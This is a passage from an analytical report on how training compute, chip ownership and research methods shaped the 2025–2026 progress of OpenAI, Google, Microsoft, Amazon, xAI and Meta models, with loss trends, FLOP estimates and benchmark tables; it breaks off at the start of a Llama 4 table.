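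Cotra, Denain and Cunningham measured the change by plotting each model's loss against its release date and fitting two straight lines, one before and one after a break in February 2026. The later line is about seven times as steep. It shows loss falling by about 0.12 in nine months, which would take more than five years at the earlier rate. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit.

The direction of the change is clearer than its size. There are at most 13 data points, and only the models from after the break determine the steeper slope. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of code is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the change GPT-4o brought in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. If the newer tokens are longer, each one is harder to predict, which would hide some of the progress made before 2026 and make the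 later acceleration look larger than it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that newer models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives some reason to think this effect is small. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight reasoning models on code, web pages and miscellaneous text, all written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result was the same with each. OpenAI's models may still differ from open-weight ones in this respect.

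GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than a year later. Part of the drop in loss during 2026 therefore only brought OpenAI's main models back to a level it had already reached with a very large training run. A line through the lowest loss achieved by each date would bend less than one through all the models.

### Did hardware or better methods cause the fall?

The post has no figures for training compute, and Raschka says he would like to see the same chart with FLOP on the horizontal axis. That would help show whether GPT-5.5 reached GPT-4.5's loss with a much smaller run, which would mean OpenAI's methods had improved. If the two runs were about the same size, its methods had gained little in more than a year.

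A rough calculation suggests that OpenAI at least had enough hardware. Under the 2020 scaling law, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76, or about 16%, would take 37 times as much compute. Thirty-seven times the compute of GPT-5's run is 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP. Half the chips OpenAI was using at the end of 2025 could do that in just under three months at 40% utilisation. The estimate of its chip count is firmer than those for most labs because OpenAI disclosed its data centres' total power capacity, which Epoch AI converts into a number of chips.

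The factor of 37 is only illustrative. The 2020 researchers measured their curve on ordinary text with older methods, and the curve leaves out the floor below which loss cannot fall. Including that floor would raise the compute required. OpenAI would also have had to make chips in many locations work together on one run. More hardware could therefore explain most of the fall, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

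The LessWrong commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that both causes contributed. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Its co-founder Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research producing results at once. On this view, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of accumulated improvements and then used chips it previously couldn't exploit. The largest runs take an estimated three to four months, which is consistent with the five or six months between Spud and the model behind GPT-6.2 Astra.

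This account seems the most plausible of the three, because it explains why the loss stayed flat for so long and then fell abruptly. It relies on Brockman's description and on guesses about which model is which, and gw doesn't claim to be certain of it. If it is right, the steep slope reflects a backlog, and loss should fall more slowly once OpenAI has worked through it.

The faster fall in loss hasn't produced a similar jump in measured capability. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's index rose from 147.1 in April 2025 to 155.1 that December, while its losses were still flat, and to 158.6 in March 2026. METR researchers suggested a reason in a note of 5 December 2026, described in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how much they gain from producing more text before they answer, which could explain why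 loss broke its trend but two capability indices didn't break theirs. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says the note had less review than its usual reports.

### Do methods matter more, or the compute that finds them?

OpenAI's record may mean that methods now matter more than the size of the final training run. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and OpenAI's models improved for years while their pretraining loss hardly changed. Ivanov finds something similar among open-weight models. Among those with the same loss, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year with newer models. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of the progress came from something other than better pretraining. He is unsure whether this holds for closed models such as OpenAI's.

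Post-training also uses compute, as does the longer reasoning it makes possible, so a lower share for pretraining doesn't mean a lower share for compute. Ivanov's calculation separates one stage of training from the rest and doesn't estimate how much compute the other stages used.

The other reading is that labs need large amounts of research compute to find the methods. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that researchers must test their ideas, which requires chips. In a simple model where researchers and experiment compute matter equally, researchers would have to work four times as fast to double the rate of discovery with the same chips. In 2024, the year it released the first reasoning models, OpenAI spent about nine times as much on research, experiments and unreleased models as on final runs.

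That head start may have lasted about a year, from OpenAI's acceleration in 2024 to Anthropic's in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both labs sped up for the same reason, large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, OpenAI's research gave it a temporary lead, since a rival with less compute eventually got the same benefit.

OpenAI's record also shows that a large research budget doesn't guarantee results. The company spent roughly $14 billion on research and training compute over 2024 and 2025, yet apart from GPT-4.5, its models' pretraining loss stayed almost flat. Much of the money may have gone to post-training, and some of the pretraining research may have produced results only in 2026. But Anthropic made the better coding model in 2024 and 2025 with less compute, which is hard to explain if research compute alone determines who finds the best methods.

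The two readings imply different outcomes for labs with few chips. If good ideas are the scarce input, such a lab should sometimes be the first to reach a new level of capability. If the scarce input is compute to test ideas, it should match the leaders after a delay but seldom overtake them. OpenAI's record can't settle this, because the company had a large research budget throughout, but it does rule out using the size of the final training run as a measure of a lab's strength.

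OpenAI acts as if total compute matters. According to Epoch AI, it has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, though some of that is for serving customers rather than research. Pachocki writes that publishing OpenAI's losses gives competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighs this concern.

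He also thinks pretraining research could see a rush of fundamental advances as soon as 2027, like the recent one in mathematics. Lorica notes that he expects AI to contribute to those discoveries. If it does, a lab could use its chips to run AI researchers as well as to test their ideas, and a lab short of chips would find it harder to make up for the shortage by hiring talented people.

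## Google, Microsoft and Amazon: the largest owners of chips

Google, Microsoft and Amazon, unlike OpenAI, own millions of AI chips, but this has not been enough to keep their models in the lead. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google has held first place only for short periods, and Microsoft's and Amazon's general-purpose models have trailed throughout.

### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, the world's chipmakers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of that capacity, up from a 63% share in early 2024. The table combines the 71% share with totals for Google and Chinese companies from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) and a total for Meta from its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

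| Owner | Capacity owned, end of 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% |
| Meta | 2.3 | 12% |
| Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle together | about 6.9 | 35% |
| Chinese companies | about 1 | 5% |
| Everyone else | about 4.8 | 24% |

The third row is the five companies' share minus Google's and Meta's. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and any that Chinese companies rent abroad.

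Much of this capacity never reaches the owner's AI lab. Epoch AI estimates that 69% of Google's chips, or 3.42 million H100-equivalents, were running at the end of 2025. Google's parent company says that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to Google Cloud, which rents chips to other companies and also runs Gemini for business customers. Epoch AI's central guess is that Google DeepMind's work accounts for 35% of the Cloud half and 57% of the other half, where it competes with advertising, search and other services:

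3.42 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million

DeepMind therefore had access to about a third of the chips Google owned, roughly as many as OpenAI rented. Its true share of the chips in operation could plausibly be anywhere from a third to two-thirds.

Ownership still gives DeepMind a cost advantage. Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Google's in-house chips, called TPUs, cost 44% less per hour to own and run than comparable Nvidia chips. DeepMind also avoids paying a cloud provider's profit margin, so it probably gets more than twice as much compute per dollar as a lab that rents Nvidia chips.

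The compute available to Microsoft's and Amazon's own labs is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says they might have a lot, given the size of their parent companies, but gives no estimate. Other developers use a large part of both companies' chips. Anthropic alone may have used more than half of Amazon's Trainium2 capacity at the end of 2025.

### Google's lead, fall and recovery

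Google's leaders saw ChatGPT as a threat to the survival of the company's search business. Google released a rival chatbot, Bard, in March 2023, merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, in April, and launched the first Gemini models in December.

Google's position has risen and fallen quickly since late 2025. The first two rows below use Epoch AI's index. The others use the Intelligence Index of the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, from its reports *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026).

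| Date | Google's best model | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First, until GPT-5.2 Pro passed it on 11 December |
| Early August 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, released in February | 8 points behind Claude Fable 5 |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with GPT-6 Astra; Google back among the top three labs |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |

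On another benchmark, LiveBench 2.0, Neon ranked first in November with 87.4%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 at 84.9% each (Faisal, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic*). Google is clearly at the frontier again, whichever of the three is slightly ahead.

The merger can't explain much of this pattern. Gemini 3 Pro took first place more than two and a half years after the merger, and the merged lab then fell behind again. The merger may have helped slowly by concentrating staff and chips on one family of models, but something else must have caused the swings of 2026.

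A larger share of the industry's compute doesn't explain DeepMind's rise in 2025 either. At the end of 2024, DeepMind had about 420,000 H100-equivalents and OpenAI about 386,000. Both labs roughly quadrupled their compute in 2025, but OpenAI's grew slightly faster on these estimates, even though DeepMind's models briefly overtook OpenAI's that year. DeepMind's 2024 figure could be half or nearly double the central estimate, though, so its compute may have grown faster than OpenAI's.

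The slump of 2026 was partly a gap in releases. Argon was Google's first proprietary model above its smaller "Flash" class in more than seven months. Google's methods had kept improving in the meantime. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 41 on Artificial Analysis's index, 11 points above the older and larger Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Argon then scored 53.

Argon improved most at agentic work, meaning long tasks that a model completes in many steps on its own. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of such tasks, against 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a test of factual knowledge, its accuracy fell from 55% to 50%. Larger pretraining runs usually improve factual knowledge, so these results suggest that Argon gained more from better post-training than from a bigger pretraining run. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Argon also responds more often that it doesn't know an answer, which lowers its accuracy on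 the factual test.

Argon also needed more inference compute to match GPT-6 Astra, producing about 62,000 tokens per task compared with Astra's 27,000. Google sold Argon at half price at launch, which made it cheaper to use than Astra, but at the standard price a task would cost $3.98, compared with $3.26 for Astra. A company with its own low-cost chips can afford the extra compute more easily than one that rents them.

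### Microsoft's MAI models

Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud and uses them in its Copilot assistant. Its own MAI models started with modest training runs. Microsoft trained MAI-1 on about 15,000 H100s. It then used 8,192 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips to train MAI-Base-1 on 33.55 trillion tokens, according to *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a Chinese summary of Microsoft's technical report. The model uses 35 billion parameters for each token, so the 6ND formula (6 × parameters × tokens) gives about 7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, roughly a ninth of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-5.

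In June 2026 Microsoft presented MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model built on that base. Microsoft said that people preferred the model to Claude Sonnet 4.6 in blind tests and that it matched Claude Opus 4.6 at coding (Tech Times, *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less*, 2026). That same month, Anthropic took first place on Epoch AI's index with a model newer than either.

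Microsoft's next run was much larger. It pretrained MAI-Base-2 in 38 days on 16,000 GB200s, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*. Epoch AI counts one GB200 as 2.53 H100s. At a typical utilisation of 30–50%, the run used between 4 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is about the scale of GPT-5. Where it falls in that range depends mostly on the numerical precision Microsoft used.

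*Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, told staff in October that Microsoft's model was better than the base model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had taken a quarter of the compute to train. If he is right about the ratio, OpenAI's run took between 1.6 × 10^26 and 5.3 × 10^26 FLOP, at least twice as much as GPT-5's. That would support the view that part of the fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 came from a return to very large runs.

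Microsoft's apparent efficiency may come partly from its partnership with OpenAI. Suleyman said the comparison drew on technical information that Microsoft holds about OpenAI's models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *微软AI负责人*. A company with that access may be able to skip experiments that the leader had to run. Suleyman also said that Microsoft's model needed a twelfth of the compute of an unnamed DeepSeek model. He presumably meant the compute needed to reach the same performance, not the compute for the whole run, because Microsoft's chips would have gone through a twelfth of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's compute in less than a day.

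By November the claim was more modest. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reported Suleyman as saying that the base model had a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's own test data, "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. Under the 2020 scaling law, getting from 0.819 to 0.76 would take about 4.5 times as much compute, so Microsoft was close to a recent OpenAI model but still some way behind the newest.

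A low pretraining loss also doesn't give Microsoft a finished product at the frontier. When it released seven models on 17 November, it emphasised price. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at about 40% of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's at 5% of the price. The company's general reasoning model was still MAI-Thinking-1.

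### Amazon's Nova models and Ergo

Amazon set up a division in 2023 to build its own foundation models, which it later sold under the name Nova. Peter DeSantis, who leads Amazon's AI work, admitted in June 2026 that the models "haven't been at the frontier" and hoped to close the gap within a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

A month later Amazon stopped developing most of its Nova models, including Premier and Omni, and put its resources into one new frontier model, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026). Omni had been a centrepiece of Amazon's annual conference less than a year earlier. *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI* (李) reported that Amazon also closed a research lab that was under two years old and gave priority to a single team under the robotics researcher Pieter Abbeel. Its headline attributes the cuts to limited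 computing resources, so Amazon, one of the world's four largest owners of AI chips, was apparently rationing them among its own researchers.

The result was Ergo, an open-weight model with 1.1 trillion parameters that Amazon released on 1 December. These are some of the scores published by Amazon (2026), alongside those of two leading closed models and of Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro:

| Test | Ergo | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra |
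|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (coding) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 75.2 | 71.2 |
| Amazon's private software tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 78.7 | 80.8 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 72.6 | 44.9 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 70.2 | 67.9 |

Amazon's Ergo nearly matches the leaders on DeepSWE, where the scores are close together, but falls far behind on the longest and hardest tasks. It beat GPT-5.5 on Amazon's private tasks, so Amazon has passed the previous generation of closed models there. But Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks Amazon reported. Chinese companies together own about 5% of the world's AI compute, and Moonshot has only part of that, plus whatever it rents abroad.

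A less favorable outside ranking, the Agent Arena Index, placed Ergo fourth among open models and 32nd overall, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon's Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026). Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in *Why Amazon isn't done with AI models yet* (Herrera, 2026) that the model keeps Amazon in contention but "doesn't leapfrog anyone".

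### Why owning chips has not been enough

Amazon's late start may have held it back, but it probably wasn't the main reason. Elon Musk founded xAI the same year Amazon set up its division, and by July 2025 xAI had completed what Epoch AI considers the largest known training run.

*Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) reports that a revised agreement with OpenAI left Microsoft free to compete with it directly. Epoch AI dates a major renegotiation to April 2026. The old terms may have limited how far Microsoft could go, but they didn't stop it from training large models. Microsoft had already built MAI-1, and it presented MAI-Thinking-1 within about two months of the renegotiation, which is very little time to pretrain a model of that size and turn it into a product.

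An explanation based on the owners' business choices fits the evidence better. Renting chips to AI labs brings in revenue at once, while a new model might fail. Herrera notes that Amazon has made billions from AI through its cloud business. Microsoft got the use of OpenAI's models in its own products and a stake in OpenAI that may be worth more than $100 billion, so it had little reason to duplicate OpenAI's work until their relationship worsened. By August 2026, Ali Farhadi, who leads Microsoft's Superintelligence team, was describing self-sufficiency in AI as a long-term mission in an interview for Foley's *Microsoft 2.5* (2026). Even Google rents chips to Anthropic, whose models outscored Google's for part of 2026.

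Poor rankings for Microsoft and Amazon are weak evidence about what compute can do, because outsiders don't know how much of it their labs received. The run for MAI-Base-2 used the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s. Microsoft already had the equivalent of 660,000 in mid-2024, including those it rented to OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's figures in a chart by Voronoi. Once Microsoft committed a small part of its fleet to one large run, it came close to a recent OpenAI model in pretraining loss, so the compute its lab could use seems to have mattered a good deal.

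Google DeepMind spent much of 2026 behind Anthropic despite probably starting the year with more compute, which is evidence against the view that compute is sufficient to stay at the frontier. Its quick return suggests that a lab with that much compute can recover after falling behind, because it has enough to release four models in seven weeks once its methods work.

A company that owns chips can in principle move them from its customers to its own researchers, which a lab that rents cannot do. In practice this takes time, because customers may have long contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute this way, and a cloud company that broke such contracts would lose the income and its reputation with other customers. Amazon is instead adding capacity, with capital spending forecast at $220 billion for 2026, but its own model team will have to compete with customers for the new chips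 too.

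## xAI: the largest data centres and a rapid rise

xAI built its first data centre mainly to train its own models, called Grok, whereas Microsoft and Amazon rented many of their chips to other AI developers. Elon Musk founded the company in March 2023 with 11 researchers, and within about two years it had joined the leading group. But Grok had fallen well behind by the spring of 2026. It caught up in August and had slipped again by October, although xAI's data centres were by then far larger than in 2025.

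SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026. It renamed the business SpaceXAI in July and SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.

### How xAI built so quickly

xAI released Grok 1 in November 2023 and called it an early beta, the best it could do with two months of training. Grok 2 followed in August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its training took 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4's, but OpenAI had released GPT-4 17 months earlier.

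xAI then acquired far more hardware. During 2024 it turned a former Electrolux site in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data centre called Colossus. It reportedly installed the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days, and later expanded the site to about 200,000.

xAI moved quickly partly because it ran portable gas generators while still working out a power agreement with the city. It had also raised more than $12 billion by the end of 2024, so it could buy its own chips. Before its merger with SpaceX, it was the only major stand-alone AI developer that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. It therefore depended less than OpenAI or Anthropic on how fast a cloud company could build.

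Other labs may be unable or unwilling to copy all of xAI's approach. Environmental groups accused xAI of running turbines in Memphis without the necessary permits. In April 2026 the NAACP and other civil rights groups sued the company, alleging that its next data centre also lacked federal air permits.

### Grok 3 and its rivals

xAI trained Grok 3 on Colossus and released it in February 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, about 15 times as much as Grok 2's, which made Grok 3 the first model in Epoch AI's data to pass 10^26. The true figure may be lower. Musk said Grok 3 had ten times the computing power of Grok 2, which would be 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP. A three-month run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation gives nearly the same answer.

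Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet that same month. Epoch AI's central estimate for it is 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but this relies on comments from Anthropic that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The true amount could be from 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP, so Grok 3 used between 3 and 42 times as much compute.

GPT-4.5, also from February 2025, was closer in scale to Grok 3. Epoch AI lists it at only 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's figure, which is hard to reconcile with reports that OpenAI used ten times as much pretraining compute as for GPT-4. A tenfold increase would be about 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly half to two-thirds of Grok 3's total.

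At launch, xAI reported that Grok 3 beat GPT-4o on AIME, a mathematics competition, and on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science problems. GPT-4o was nine months old and had been trained with perhaps a twelfth of the compute. xAI also said that Grok 3's reasoning version beat o3-mini-high, the strongest setting of a small OpenAI reasoning model. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart showed Grok's score using its most common answer over 64 attempts but didn't give OpenAI's model the same advantage. These results show that xAI had caught up with models that rivals trained on much less compute, but not that it had a clear lead.

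### What reinforcement learning added to Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, less than five months after Grok 3. Palazzolo, in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*, reported the company's statement that it had used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as it had for Grok 3. xAI's launch presentation also indicated that reinforcement learning had used as much compute as pretraining, which TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) describes as a first for the industry. Until 2024 the usual ratio had been about 1 to 100.

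The equal split probably referred to chip time rather than operations. In reinforcement learning, a model spends much of its time generating attempts one token at a time, and the chips often sit idle until data arrives from memory. If the chips complete a quarter as many operations per hour as in pretraining, three months of each stage on 100,000 H100s would come to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP for pretraining and 0.8 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, or 3.9 × 10^26 in total.

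Epoch AI gives a higher estimate for Grok 4 of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the training took 246 million H100-hours, cost $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. At the usual 30–50% utilisation, that many chip-hours would give 2.7–4.4 × 10^26 FLOP, so reaching 5 × 10^26 would require unusually efficient training or lower numerical precision. Epoch AI warns that it had to rely on vague statements from xAI.

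Reinforcement learning quickly improved xAI's models. Grok 4 had the same price as Grok 3 and apparently about the same amount of pretraining, so most of the gain probably came from later stages of training. TBPN Digest reports that Grok 4 scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very hard academic questions, against 26.9% for the next-best model. xAI launched a more powerful version, Grok 4 Heavy, at the same time, so some launch scores may be for that version rather than the standard model.

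Grok 4 also scored 100% on AIME 2025. TBPN Digest takes this as a sign that the answers had leaked into the training data. A perfect score doesn't prove a leak, but it means the test can't distinguish Grok 4 from a better model.

The gain looks smaller on Epoch AI's index. Grok 4 only matched the best score OpenAI had reached three months earlier, and GPT-5 passed that score a month later with roughly an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. Grok 4 scored 5 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about 15 times the compute, but the frontier was rising by about 5 points every four or five months.

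xAI may have had weaker methods than its rivals because it had spent less time on experiments. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in remarks quoted by Transformer that a lab wants to know it has "algorithmically got the right thing" before it pays for a large run. Reinforcement learning also needs many well-designed tasks, and more chips don't supply those by themselves. Whatever the cause, xAI seems to have needed much more training compute than OpenAI or Anthropic to reach a similar level in 2025.

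### Colossus 2 and Grok's changing rank

xAI began clearing land for a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, in February 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* uses satellite images and a SpaceX filing to trace its growth. A first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips was running by October 2025. By June 2026 the site had capacity equivalent to 1.1 million H100s and 946 megawatts of IT power, which is the power available to its computing equipment. San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average.

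Colossus 2 was the largest operating AI data centre in September 2026. In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put an Amazon site in New Carlisle, built for Anthropic, slightly ahead at 1,037 megawatts, though the difference was well within the margin of error. Colossus 2 was first again by 6 December, with 1,246 megawatts, according to TMTPost's *马斯克：Colossus 2数据中心IT电力容量将在约30天内翻倍*. Musk said its capacity would double within about 30 days.

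xAI owned the largest site but didn't have the most compute. At the end of 2025 it was using about 615,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of OpenAI's total, so the record-sized Grok 4 training run came from a lab with less compute overall than its main rivals.

The next table compares the growth of Colossus 2 with Grok's scores. The scores come from Epoch AI's index, Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) and Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, which covers areas such as finance and software.

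| Date | Colossus 2 capacity (H100-equivalents) | Best or newest Grok model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 278,000 | Grok 4 | 146.9 on Epoch AI's index, fourth of the five American labs |
| April 2026 | 556,000 | Grok 4.3 | 38 on Artificial Analysis's index |
| August 2026 | 1,112,000 | Grok 4.6 | 61 on Artificial Analysis's index, level with OpenAI and just behind Anthropic |
| October 2026 | 1,112,000 | Grok 4.7 | 55% on the Vals Index, sixth |

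Grok improved by 23 points between April and August, while the capacity of Colossus 2 doubled. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Grok 4.6 ties Claude Opus 5 atop the Agentic AI benchmark* (2026) reports that Grok 4.6 also tied for first in Artificial Analysis's ranking for agentic work. On long office tasks, it needed about half as many steps and a quarter as many input tokens as Claude Opus 5.

The doubling probably doesn't explain much of this improvement. Most of the gain had already come with Grok 4.5 on 8 July, only weeks after the newest chips came online. xAI said it trained that model on tens of thousands of GB300 chips, and the company already had about 110,000 of them at Colossus 2 in April.

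Better training tasks may have mattered more. Grok 4.5 was the first model that xAI developed with Cursor, a coding-tool company that SpaceX later bought for $60 billion. The model's reinforcement learning covered hundreds of thousands of tasks, mostly in software engineering. This fits its particularly strong agentic results, although xAI still needed many chips to train on so many tasks.

xAI's return to the top group was brief. By 27 October Anthropic and OpenAI held the first five places on a revised version of the index from Artificial Analysis (2026), and Google held the sixth. Grok 4.7 was then five weeks old. On the Vals Index it was 14 points behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 8 behind GPT-6 Astra, and it also trailed models from Meta and the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi. xAI was still a strong developer in late 2026, but no longer level with the leaders on these measures.

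### How much of the capacity trains Grok

Much of the computing power in these data centres now serves xAI's competitors. In May 2026 Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, the original site, which has more than 220,000 chips (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month and also uses part of Colossus 2. Wccftech reports a separate agreement to supply Google with the equivalent of 110,000 Nvidia chips for $920 million a month.

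Epoch AI's account implies that Colossus 2 had about 440,000 chips in June, which brings the total for Colossus 1 and 2 to about 660,000. If Google's share comes from these sites, the Google deal and the lease of Colossus 1 cover about half of that total. Anthropic also takes an undisclosed share of Colossus 2, so xAI would have less than half left for its own use, including Grok.

The chips at Colossus 2 are newer and faster, so xAI's remaining share could be as large as 830,000 H100-equivalents. That would exceed all the compute xAI used at the end of 2025, but Anthropic's undisclosed share could bring the total well below that level. xAI can use only part of its share to train new models because it also has to run Grok for its users. It trained Grok 4.5 on less than a quarter of the chips at Colossus 2, even if "tens of thousands" means nearly 100,000.

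Reports differ on why xAI gave up Colossus 1. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that mismatched chips and delays in communication made it hard to connect the site to SpaceX's other data centres. xAI trained Grok 3 and Grok 4 at the site, so Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* overstates the problem when it claims that xAI couldn't train Grok there. But a mixture of chips can slow a large training run, since fast chips often have to wait for slower ones before the next step. Building quickly may have left xAI with a site that was less useful for later models.

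Musk said xAI no longer needed Colossus 1 because Colossus 2 was running. Weak demand for Grok may be another reason. Russell Brandom of TechCrunch, quoted in 512 Pixels' *Anthropic Taking Over All Capacity of xAl’s First Memphis Data Center*, wrote that Grok's usage had plummeted after scandals earlier in 2026 over sexual deepfakes users had made with its image generator.

At the reported prices, the two rental deals bring in about $26 billion a year, eight times xAI's revenue in 2025. SpaceX would need to expect a great deal from a better Grok model to turn down that income.

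### Why xAI rose so fast

The timing suggests compute was important. The founders had already been at xAI for Grok 1 and Grok 2, but Grok joined the leading models only after Colossus gave the company at least ten times as much training compute. A small team with the same skills and the chips of early 2024 probably couldn't have produced Grok 3 by February 2025.

The founders' experience probably helped xAI use those chips well. Igor Babuschkin, its chief engineer, had worked at Google DeepMind, and several other founders were established AI researchers. Access to chips can't fully explain xAI's rise, because Meta had more compute at the end of 2025 but its best model was much weaker.

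xAI could also copy methods that others had spent years developing. It released a reasoning version of Grok about five months after OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. Musk said in court in April 2026 that xAI had "partly" used distillation from OpenAI's models to develop Grok. Some of the compute behind Grok's success may therefore have been OpenAI's.

Published methods were available to every lab, though, so they can't explain why xAI caught up when most other start-ups did not. Most likely, xAI's experienced staff could apply known methods quickly once they had an exceptional number of chips. If so, compute was necessary for xAI's rise, but a company without the same people might have gained much less from the same compute.

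### Why it slipped

Staff departures are an obvious explanation for xAI's weak position in early 2026. About half of the co-founders had left by February, and all 11 had gone by the end of March. xAI also reorganised its teams after the merger and again in April and May.

But Grok 4.6 nearly matched the best models in August, after the founders had left. Either their departure did less damage than it seemed to, or Cursor's staff and data made up for some of the loss. The reorganisations could have delayed work in the spring without doing lasting harm.

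xAI also divided its attention among many products. In the second half of 2025 it introduced animated companions, a video generator, an online encyclopedia and a game studio. There is no good estimate of how many researchers or chips these projects used, so their effect on Grok's rank is uncertain. The image scandal has a clearer connection to compute, because lower usage left capacity that SpaceX could rent out.

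The merger made xAI part of a company with other ways to make money from its chips. SpaceX went public in June 2026, soon after signing the lease with Anthropic. The leases may have helped pay for the expansion of Colossus 2, but they also gave two of xAI's strongest competitors more compute. Anthropic and OpenAI released better models in the following months, so Grok could fall behind even as it improved.

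A different explanation is that larger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains. R&D World suggested this when xAI missed its plan to launch Grok 5 by the end of 2025. In November 2026, the newest Grok was still 4.7. The delay alone is weak evidence, since staff turnover or technical problems could also have caused it. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell rapidly during 2026, which makes a general limit on scaling less likely.

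xAI's slip is also only a limited test of whether compute is sufficient, because the company started 2026 with less compute than its main rivals and then rented much of its new capacity to competitors. A model trained on most of Colossus 2 would be a better test, but SpaceX would have to keep those chips for Grok.

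## Meta: the Llama 4 setback and the Muse models

Meta had more chips than xAI but for a long time got less from them. At the end of 2025, its best model was still Llama 4 Maverick, which was eight months old and 22 points behind OpenAI's best on Epoch AI's index. By then Meta was rebuilding its research team and training methods, and the Muse models that followed in 2026 were far better. Comparing Meta's models before and after the rebuild offers a rare look at what talent and methods can do, although Meta's chip supply also grew over the same period.

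### The compute behind Llama 4

Meta announced Llama 4, a family of three mixture-of-experts models, in April 2025. It released Scout and Maverick with open weights and previewed a much larger model, Behemoth, which was still in training. The parameter and token counts below come from *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent summary of Meta's disclosures. The last column applies the 6ND formula to the parameters each model uses per token.

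| Model | Parameters used per token | Total parameters | Training tokens | Estimated training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
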